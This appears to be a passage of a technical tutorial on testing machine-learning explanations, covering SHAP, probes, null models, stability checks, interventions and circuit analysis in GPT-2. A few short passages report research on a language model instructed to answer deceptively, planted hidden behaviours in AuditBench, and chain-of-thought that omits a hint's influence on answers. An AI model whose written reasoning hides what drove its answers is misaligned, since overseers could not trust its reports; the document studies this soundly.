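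Martin and Haufe's fix uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Their version of the Shapley value measures what carbohydrates reveal about diabetes when someone sets the glucose reading to 129, instead of observing that it is 129. Setting the reading cuts its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates score 0. This method requires knowing the graph and assuming that no hidden variable influences several of the variables in it. Even then, the scores don't measure the effects of treatments. A high glucose reading still gets a positive score, although it results from diabetes and lowering it would not cure anyone. Finding a treatment's effect requires an experiment or a causal analysis of the treatment itself.

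### Borrowing a method for another job

People often take the output of one family of methods and use it as if it came from another. Chen and colleagues call this cross-cluster adaptation and say it is common and usually ad hoc. Each kind of adaptation relies on an assumption, and the loan model and a few simple formulas provide counterexamples to all of these assumptions.

| Result | Borrowed as | Assumption | Where it fails |
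|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score | Local slope | The output changes at a steady rate between baseline and input | For 4x − x² at 3, the score divided by the distance from the baseline is +1, but the slope is −2 |
| Slope | Importance relative to a baseline | The same | For 1 − e^(−5x) at 1, the slope is 0.034, but the output is 0.993 higher than at 0 |
| Feature attribution | Counterfactual | The feature with the largest score is the cheapest to change | Raising the applicant's income to the average takes $20,000, but $10,000 more in savings would be enough |
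| Counterfactual | Feature attribution | The features that change are the most important | The cheapest change involves only her balance, but her income cost her twice as many points against the average applicant |
| Local surrogate | Counterfactual | The surrogate still matches the model after the change | A surrogate fitted to changes of up to $5,000 always predicts a refusal, so it offers her no way to get the loan |
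| Local surrogate | Feature attribution | The baseline lies within the surrogate's neighbourhood | The same surrogate gives income no weight, but an income of $70,000 would get her the loan |

The formula 1 − e^(−5x), from Sarpong and Commey, illustrates saturation. The output climbs steeply at first and has almost levelled off by x = 1. The slope there is nearly zero, although x accounts for almost the whole output. For this reason, a heat map of slopes can leave an important part of a photograph blank. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because it doesn't rely only on the slope at the input.

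Sometimes the motive for borrowing is presentation. In Chen and colleagues' tennis racket example, the team has a method that finds which regions of a photograph must change before the detector stops reporting a racket. The team displays these regions as a heat map because data scientists find that format more intuitive. But suppose the detector needs to see both the strings and the player, and the strings are easier to alter. The heat map would mark the strings and leave the player blank. If the team was checking whether the detector relies on the player, it would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

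An explanation produced for one question can sometimes answer another, and reusing it may take less work than producing a new one, but it needs to be tested against the new question. For example, if a counterfactual is derived from attribution scores, running the model on it shows whether the decision changes, and comparing it with other changes shows whether it is reasonably small.

### Information a network holds but doesn't use

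When researchers study a network's internals, the mismatch between question and answer often lies in a verb such as "represents" or "uses". Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers hope to establish with what the evidence supports.

| Method | What researchers want to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with this concept | A classifier can read the concept from the activations |
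| Sparse autoencoder | These features are the model's own concepts | These features reproduce the activations well while few are active at once |
| Written descriptions of features | This feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Circuit search | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

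A concept can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, and a model can use a concept that is hard to read from its activations. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count black shapes, and it learned to do so perfectly. The network divides a picture into patches and keeps separate activations for each one. It also has an extra set of activations, called the CLS token, from which it produces its answer.

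In the final layers, a probe could decode the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the patches containing shapes. But when Huang and Chang replaced those patches' activations with ones from a picture with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but replacing the activations did change the answer. When they copied a shape's activations from a picture of two shapes into a picture of that shape alone, the answer changed from 1 to 2.

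They tentatively suggest that the CLS token collects the count from the patches in the middle layers, after which the copies left in the patches no longer matter. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, but they tested only one network on an artificial task. The results show that a probe's accuracy, high or low, doesn't prove whether the network uses the information.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They started with an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. They then ranked the features twice, first by how closely each one matched the probe's direction and then by how strongly it affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the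 top 100 on both lists, although chance would produce fewer than one.

Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing as many features that were high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Part of this difference is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The difference also shrank when they ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, with shared features changing 12% of the answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The result is still evidence against reading a probe's direction as a list of what the model uses.

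Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. Among 800 statements, 86 answers switched from true to false and only four switched the other way. It is fair to claim that these features influence the answer, but not that they control honesty.

Information can also be readable from a layer while making up very little of what the layer contains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) tested this by reversing the usual procedure and reconstructing a network's activations from known properties of the input. It found that a probe could recover speech sounds from the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. The reconstruction measures how prominent the information is, not whether the model uses it.

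Anyone who wants to claim that a network uses a piece of information has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features or components provides a comparison.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

To measure how common this is, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allowed. Most of these described the results of an intervention in terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit", which suggest that the researchers have found the model's one mechanism. About 12% of all the claims similarly overstated what correlations alone had shown.

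Language models labelled the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong each one was. Many researchers also use "encodes" as shorthand for "a probe can read". The figure therefore measures loose wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as a rate of false findings.

Lin and Liu looked more closely at ten papers on the internal workings of networks, including work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and probes. A coder recorded four things about each paper.

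| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Two explicitly and eight implicitly, none with the basis for the claim |
| Does the main text state the assumptions behind it? | None in a dedicated section, six partly, four not at all |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption could be false? | None fully, three partly, seven not at all |
| Does a good score on some measure stand in for the assumptions? | Five yes, three partly, two no |

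The last question concerns the same mismatch as in the probe example. Suppose researchers switch on a feature from a sparse autoencoder and the model's behaviour changes as expected. This shows that the feature affects behaviour, but they would have to assume that it is one of the model's basic units. Lin and Liu cite evidence against that assumption from an experiment by Leask and colleagues, in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

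The audit can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both about how such scores can fail, so they were not typical.

In a larger check of 30 papers, two coders found no dedicated sections on assumptions, but they had read only the titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal one. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The audit is therefore more useful as a set of four questions to ask about a paper than as a measurement of the field.

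### When methods disagree

As the copied-feature example showed, two methods can give different results for the same prediction and both be right. Averaging the results doesn't help. For 4x − x² at x = 3, the attribution is 3 and the slope is −2. Their average, 0.5, measures neither how much x contributed to the output nor how the output responds to a small change in x.

Sarpong and Commey suggest an order for checking why methods differ. The methods must explain the same output, such as the points or the decision, and use the same features, since a score for a pixel isn't comparable with a score for a region. Their baselines and treatment of unknown features must also match. The researcher should then measure how much error each method's approximation adds. A difference counts as a real disagreement between methods only if it remains after these checks.

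Approximation error shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a program saves time by comparing the refused applicant with only two of the four applicants in the group.

| Applicants used for comparison | Income | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 income with $4,000, and $70,000 with $9,000 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $55,000 income with $14,000, and $40,000 with $15,000 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| All four | −0.125 | −0.375 |

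Two runs of the same program could produce opposite rankings. Using more applicants would catch this error, but checking that the scores add up correctly wouldn't, because every row adds up to −0.5. But when the bank compared her with the average input, both scores were 0, and more sampling wouldn't bring them closer to −0.125 and −0.375, because that difference comes from the baseline.

Even exact methods with the same output and baseline can compute different things. For the model f = x₁ × x₂², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is zero unless both features are present, so the Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each. Integrated Gradients adds up each feature's contribution as both increase together from 0 to 1, and it assigns 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂ because x₂ is squared. The choice between them depends on whether the question is about the features being present or about increasing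 them gradually.

*GRANITE* (2026) similarly defines disagreement as a difference that comes from how methods fill in missing features or divide up the joint effects of several features. A single method can also give different explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how covering parts of an image with a grey square can highlight different areas depending on the square's size.

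Explanations may also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model that made identical predictions, and found that they gave importance to different features in more than a third of cases. In its example, two models rate the same defendant as high-risk, but one relies most on prior convictions and the other on age. Each explanation may be true of its own model, so neither supports a statement about why the defendant is dangerous. Naming the model in the claim avoids this error.

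If two programs are supposed to compute exactly the same quantity for the same model, and their results don't get closer with larger samples, at least one program contains an error. Testing both on a small model with a known answer, such as x₁ × x₂², can show which.

### A test before reporting

You can catch most of these mismatches by writing down the claim and the quantity the method computed, then trying to name a case where the quantity would be the same but the claim would be false. Occasionally there is no such case. For example, "The model approves this application with $14,000 in the account" is a claim about one output, and running the model produces that output.

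The tennis racket team claims that the detector finds 10% of the rackets only because a player is there. The team measured the share of rackets that the detector missed after an editor removed the player, which was 40 out of 400. The team has more to do, because the two shares would differ if the editing left a smear beside the handle and the smear made the detector fail.

The team can test for this by returning to the original photographs and having the editor erase and repaint an equally large piece of background next to each racket, leaving the player in place. If the detector then misses hardly any rackets, the claim holds. If it misses 30, the player may account for only about ten of the earlier 40 misses, or 2.5% of the rackets. The team had decided to retrain the model at 5%, so the correctly computed 10% would have led it to the wrong decision. A team without time for the extra edits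 should report only how often the detector fails on edited photographs and leave the player's role open.

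## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

An explanation can answer the right question and still describe the model wrongly. The easiest check is to ask experts whether the explanation makes sense, and this was the most common check among the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. But the experts' approval is weak evidence, because wrong explanations can make sense too. Suppose experts approve 90% of correct explanations and 60% of incorrect ones. If half of a team's 100 explanations are correct, experts will approve 45 correct ones and 30 incorrect ones. An approved explanation then has a 60% chance of being correct, compared with 50% before the review.

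An expert's disapproval of an explanation can also mislead. Doctors might well have rejected the claim that the pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death, but the claim was true of the model and exposed its error. Experts are more useful for suggesting what to test. The tests vary in how much work they take and in what they can establish.

| Check | What it takes | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
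|---|---|---|---|
| Null models | Often one extra run of the network per comparison | The result depends on something the model learned | Whether the explanation is correct |
| Repeated runs | Several times the cost of the explanation, and sometimes retraining | The result is not an accident of sampling or training | Whether the method makes the same mistake every time |
| Interventions | Runs on altered inputs or activations | The parts ranked highest affect the output more than others do | Whether the same holds for other alterations |
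| Planted ground truth | Usually training new models | The method can find a mechanism of that kind | Whether it can find subtler ones |

### Null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so it produced some false positives by chance.

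The same can happen with a neural network. The base version of BERT, a language model, has 12 layers, so a researcher who probes each layer for ten properties runs 120 tests. If none of the properties is present and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about six tests (120 × 0.05) will give false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%.

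Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough with neural networks, because a probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers recorded its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in the activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen. A likely reason is that even random weights turn different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with a word such as "awful", even though the network hasn't worked out whether the sentence is positive.

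A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. Different null models answer different questions.

| Null model | What a result better than the null suggests |
|---|---|
| The same network with all its weights random | The result depends on training |
| The same network with random weights in some layers only | Training those layers added something |
| A version saved partway through training | The result depends on what the network learned later |
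| The same activations with shuffled labels | The activations are really related to the labels |
| The same activations after a random rotation | The result depends on particular units, not just on the overall arrangement |

Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the random copy of BERT, because its activations were related to sentiment. A random rotation would not have revealed it either, because an ordinary linear probe can adjust its weights to undo the rotation.

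To test a finding, a researcher applies the same method to B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models with a result at least as strong) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from the trained network with 82% accuracy, and from 20 random networks with 70% to 80%. The p-value is the share of all 21 networks, including the trained one, that reach at least 82%. Only the trained network does, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network had also reached 82%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. The trained network is included because, if training made no difference, it would be just one of 21 similar networks, with a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. With 20 random networks, p therefore can't be lower than 0.048, while with 100 it can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01.

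*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test with 100 random copies of BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Training may still have made a difference, and the gap between the trained network and the random copies did grow towards the later layers. In a similar test on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word and survives random layers, so the test doesn't count it as something training added.

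A third test measured how well a probe could locate places from their names using the representations in Pythia-160m, another small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers after them. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the word representations alone, and about 38% after the random layers. It did clearly better on the final layers of the trained network than on those of the randomised version, so the trained layers had learned something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

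Running 120 tests can take far more than the 20 null models that are enough for one. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be about 0.0004 or less, which requires at least 2,399 null models. If the scores are comparable across tests, you can instead use 20 null models and record each one's best score across all 120 tests. Any score from the trained network that beats all 20 of these best scores passes at the 5% level.

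In an early use of null models, in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that affect an image network's output. They found that the maps could still look plausible after the network's weights were randomised. But a map that looks the same doesn't prove that the method ignores the model. Suppose a method multiplies each pixel's brightness by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel. Black pixels have zero brightness, so they always score zero, and a bright racket on a black background produces a racket-shaped map whatever the weights are. The scores inside the outline may have changed completely. A map that changes doesn't prove that the method is correct either, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would also produce a new map for each network. Measuring how much the scores change is therefore better than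 judging the maps by eye, and passing the test is only a minimum requirement.

### Stability and confidence intervals

An explanation that beats its null models may still change when someone reruns the method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German credit records, in which a neural network confidently rejects an applicant. One run of SHAP lists loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history. Each run fills in the unknown features from a different random sample of 100 past applicants.

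Such a complete change is not typical of those records, where the most important feature kept first place in about 96% to 97% of runs. On a larger credit dataset, the top feature kept first place in only 70% of runs, and two runs disagreed about which feature was top 42.9% of the time. The scores changed only slightly, but when two features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, so a report should call them tied.

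Confidence intervals can show whether a ranking is secure. Suppose the bank has thousands of past applicants, a quarter of them like each of the four used to test the balance rule. To explain the refusal of the applicant with 58 points, it compares her with a random sample of them. Her income score minus her balance score is 0, −1, 1 or 1, depending on which kind of applicant she is compared with. The average is 0.25, which means that her balance counted more heavily against her than her income did. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.83, so with n sampled applicants the 95% interval is roughly

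estimated difference ± 1.96 × 0.83 / √n

With 25 applicants the margin is 0.33, so an estimate of 0.25 would leave the order uncertain. With 100 applicants the margin is 0.16, so the same estimate would be enough to rank balance first.

A larger sample reduces this kind of error, but not differences that come from training. Hwang and colleagues found that on small datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did, while on large ones the reverse was true. Which source of variation to test depends on the question. An applicant refused by a particular model needs an explanation that is stable when the bank reruns SHAP on that model. A claim about which features such models generally rely on should also hold after retraining.

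Retraining is a particular problem for feature rankings when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, discuss a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Models trained on the same data with different random seeds can be equally accurate, yet some rely more on income and others more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same across these models must be wrong for some of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues proved this in general and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

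Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP scores and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small. For M models, they calculate

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

and treat the order as unstable if Z is below 1.96. Suppose that across 25 models, income scores 0.01 higher than the debt ratio on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then Z = 0.01 / (0.05/5) = 1, so the two are tied. Their formula for the number of models needed, 2.71 × (standard deviation / average difference)², gives 68 here. An average over that many models would put the two features in the right order about 95% of the time.

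However, the average may not describe any one of the models, so the bank should still explain a refusal using the model that made it. The bank could add that the reasons might differ if the model were retrained.

A scientist who wants to know how much a feature matters in the world needs an interval that also allows for errors in the model. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) derives such intervals for two common summaries, the average absolute and average squared SHAP values. Calculating these averages directly from a fitted model can bias the result. If a feature has no effect but errors give it SHAP values of +0.02 for half the cases and −0.02 for the rest, its average absolute value is 0.02 instead of zero. The paper's estimator adds terms that cancel the main effects of such errors.

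The absolute value is also difficult to handle because its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual formulas fail. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |x| with the smooth function |x| × tanh(β|x|), and increase β as the data grow to bring the curve closer to |x|. The resulting intervals describe the true relationship between the features and the outcome, so they can't show whether SHAP is accurate about a particular bank's model.

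Other recent work reports more than a single score. *RoSHAP* (2026) examines the distribution of a feature's scores over repeated samples. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates ranges for SHAP scores in decision trees and random forests. It uses a statistical model that replaces each proportion with a range, which is wider when there are fewer cases. In a common version of that model, three defaults among four borrowers give a range of 60% to 80%, while 300 among 400 give a narrow range around 75%.

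A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a program that always named income first would be perfectly stable. Hwang and colleagues found a less obvious example in a common shortcut for SHAP, which replaces the background sample of past cases with a few typical ones. The shortcut greatly reduced the differences between runs, but on the larger credit dataset it often gave a different top three features from SHAP with all the training data as background. For a decision tree, the difference exceeded the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples. The results differed because using typical cases changed the baseline, and therefore the quantity SHAP computed.

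### Changing what the explanation says matters

An intervention test checks a prediction that follows from the explanation. If a heat map marks certain regions of a photograph as important, covering them should change the output more than covering other regions. The comparison is necessary because covering any tenth of a photograph may change the output. A tester can cover 20 random sets of regions of the same size and shape, and count how many change the output at least as much as the marked regions do. The formula for null models then gives a p-value.

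The change a test makes to the input has to match the quantity the method computed. For the model 4x − x² at x = 3, setting x to its baseline of 0 lowers the output by 3, so the score of +3 passes. A tester who raised x to 4 and expected the output to rise would wrongly conclude that the method had failed. Removing parts one at a time can also miss parts that can substitute for each other, such as the two components of the toy network.

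Altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. In the extreme case of the copied feature, the two features are always equal, and the model x1 + 10(x1 − x2) outputs 1 when both are 1. If a tester sets only x1 to 0, the output falls to −10, a value no real input could produce. Marginal Shapley values rely on the same impossible inputs, so this test would favour them over conditional Shapley values regardless of which suited the question.

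One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic, such as repainted background or values from similar records, but the result then depends on the quality of the replacement. Another is to retrain the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar, but this shows what a new model can learn without the missing part rather than what the original model used. The racket team's extra edits to the background often work better, because they measure how much damage the editing alone does.

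Researchers can also intervene inside a network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of changing sparse autoencoder features. They studied GPT-2 Small, an older language model, using an autoencoder that rewrites one layer's activations as 32,768 features.

1. They trained two probes to judge from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. A linear probe was right 76% of the time and a small neural network 74%.
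2. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler slope-based method to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' judgements, averaged over many sentences.
3. They raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Because the autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, they compared each result with a run that passed through the autoencoder without any edit.

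They then compared the scores with the effects for 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. These are the results for the neural network probe:

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
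| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Slope-based method | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The methods agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was a poor guide to whether their scores matched the measured effects.

Smaller samples gave even weaker results. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew 20 features at random ten times, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. In their full set of more than 30 uncorrected tests, two had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance alone would produce.

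SHAP scored each feature's contribution to a probe, but the interventions measured the effect on GPT-2, so the study doesn't show that SHAP was wrong about the probe. SHAP values are exact for a linear model, and all three methods give the same scores for the linear probe. Yet those scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effect and about zero with its direction. The mismatch must come from something other than error in the SHAP values, such as the difference between what helps a probe recognise sentiment and what changes GPT-2's next word. The methods may also have agreed with each other partly because they were all explaining the same probe.

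Averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's average over the test sentences and its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. The probe's weights alone, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual sentences also did better on direction than the averaged scores, though their correlations were only about 0.1.

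The results are good evidence against using SHAP on a probe to find out what causes a language model's behavior. They are weaker evidence about SHAP's accuracy when researchers apply it directly to the model they want to explain. The results also come from one small model, one layer and one task.

### Planting a known answer

On an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation would be. Researchers can get round this by building a model with a known shortcut and checking whether the method finds it. For example, the racket team could add a small blue mark to every training photograph that contains a racket, and then:

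1. train some detectors on the marked photographs and others on the originals
2. confirm that the first group uses the mark, by adding it to photographs without rackets and seeing whether the detectors report one
3. run the explanation method on all the detectors, and have someone read the results without knowing which is which
4. count how often the reader correctly reports reliance on the mark, and how often the reader reports it by mistake.

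The second step matters because a network doesn't always learn the shortcut its designers intended. The fourth step guards against a method that also indicates shortcuts in networks that don't use them. If a reader using the method reports the mark for 18 of 20 detectors that use it and for 15 of 20 that don't, a positive report is only weak evidence that a detector uses the mark.

Researchers have planted mechanisms in language models too, such as the two separate rules in Makou and colleagues' small models and the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. The agents in *AuditBench* sometimes failed to use good evidence, so a failure in such a test may come from whoever interprets the tool's output rather than from the tool. Scoring the tool and the interpreter separately helps distinguish these cases.

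Planting a known change in the input takes less computation because it needs no new training. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this with 100 pairs of sentences. In some pairs they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment, and in others they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They first checked whether GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction, since a measurement that missed most of these obvious changes would be useless for judging explanations. It did in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions.

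Xie and Al-Moubayed then tested whether attribution scores could identify the autoencoder features that had changed. They measured the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also have contributed, because SHAP compared each sentence with typical sentences instead of its unedited version. A deleted word that is also missing from the typical sentences would have little effect on the scores.

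The choice of comparison features can also bias such a test. If researchers chose the unchanged features for their high SHAP scores, SHAP would almost certainly fail the test, so Xie and Al-Moubayed chose them at random.

A planted shortcut is usually simpler and stronger than anything a model learns by itself, so a method that finds the blue mark might still miss reliance on a player's posture. The team learns more if the method fails, because a method that misses an obvious shortcut can't support the claim that a model has none.

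### Explanations in words

A written explanation can imply predictions to test, even though it has no scores to compare with measured effects. For example, a bank's software might output the explanation that an applicant was refused because of her low balance and that her age made no difference. If so, the model should approve her with enough extra savings, and its decision should stay the same if only her age changes. Running the model on both altered applications tests the explanation, as long as whoever wrote it had not already seen the results.

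Testers need a baseline for these predictions, because people can often guess correctly without an explanation. If 90% of the tested changes leave the decision the same, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 90% of the time. Testers should therefore have one group predict from the application alone and another from the application and the explanation. They should also include enough cases where the decision changes. Kim and colleagues scored explanations of their survival game using predictions of this kind.

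Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer, even if it looks like one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which such reasoning did not match the model's computation, and points out that many plausible explanations can fit any behaviour after the fact.

One way to test a model's written reasoning is to add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. Suppose the hint changes the model's answer to B on 40 of 100 questions, and the hint appears in the written reasoning for ten of those. The reasoning then omitted the hint's influence in 30 of 40 cases, or 75%. This percentage covers only the questions where the hint changed the answer. Because a model's answers can also vary by chance, the tester should ask each question several times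 with and without the hint.

If a model takes actions, such as editing files or running programs, the tester can also keep a separate record of what the model did. Comparing that record with the written reasoning shows which actions the reasoning left out.

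## Explaining internal computation by repeated hypothesis and test

Explaining what happens inside a neural network usually takes many rounds of testing, because each result suggests what to test next. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three stages: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. If a description fails, researchers have to revise it or split the network differently. For a single behaviour, the work becomes a loop:

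1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that shows it and a metric that measures it.
2. Choose the units to study, such as layers, attention heads or the features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Patch the units to find which ones affect the metric.
4. State what each of these units does, and predict the result of an intervention that nobody has run yet.
5. Run the intervention, then keep, revise or discard the hypothesis.
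6. Test the finished circuit as a whole.

Researchers may repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, but their papers usually present only the final description, so readers can't tell how many hypotheses failed first. This matters because someone who tries enough descriptions may find one that passes by luck.

No choice of units is clearly right. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Autoencoder features can be easier to label, but they reproduce the network's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. A circuit made of such features may therefore leave out much of what the model does.

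### A worked circuit from 2022

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a model with only 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is now mainly of historical interest. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model performs indirect object identification. If a sentence starts by saying that Mary and John went to the store, and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

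The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher on 99.3% of prompts.

They chose as units the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. To find the important heads, they used path patching, which replaces a head's signal only along chosen connections and so separates its direct effect on a target from its effects through other heads. The replacement signals came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They started at the output and worked backwards.

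| Question | Heads found | Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which heads directly raise the right name's score? | Three late heads, the "name movers" | They copy whichever name they attend to | Feed them other names and check the five words they promote most | The name was among the five more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| What directs the name movers to Mary? | Four middle heads | They turn the name movers away from John | Replace the signals these heads send to the name movers | The name movers attended more to John and less to Mary |
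| What informs the middle heads? | Four earlier heads | They pass on where John first appeared, not the name itself | Change the position or the name in their signals | Changing the position caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the middle heads, and changing the name less than 8% |

The last test shows why step 4 requires a new prediction. Removing the earlier heads would hurt performance whether they passed on a name or a position, so only changing the name and position separately could distinguish the two hypotheses.

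Together, the heads seem to find the name that appears twice, turn attention away from it, and copy the other one. To check for missing heads, Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit, along with heads that work against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The final circuit had 26 heads.

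When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average signals, the logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model depends on finding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. With a matching sentence about John, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

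The circuit never fully explained the behaviour. It covers only attention heads, but the model also has layers called MLPs, and it couldn't do the task when the researchers removed all of them except the first.

### Choices that change the result

Patching can only find components that respond to a difference between the original and altered prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of names in the prompts determines which components a researcher can find. Its original prompt mentions John and Mary, then mentions John again as the giver.

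| Names in the altered prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John and Alice, then John | Where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John, then Mary | The name of the recipient, but not its position |
| John and Mary, then Mary | The name and position of the recipient |
| Alice and Bob, then Charlie | All the components that help to find the recipient |

They recommend exploring with small changes, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, researchers should vary everything the circuit supposedly responds to.

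Researchers can also replace a signal with zeros or with its average over many prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that this choice partly defines the task. Zeros remove all the information in a signal, including that a name should come next. Averages over similar prompts remove only the information about which name it is. A circuit found with zeros may therefore need components that make the model output a name, which a circuit found with averages doesn't need.

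The choice of replacement value also affects automated searches. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's value with the one from an altered prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. On a task about completing years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But ACDC and two other algorithms seemed to miss parts of the known circuits in two small hand-built networks. These circuits included connections that matter only when researchers replace signals with zeros, whereas the algorithms used values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

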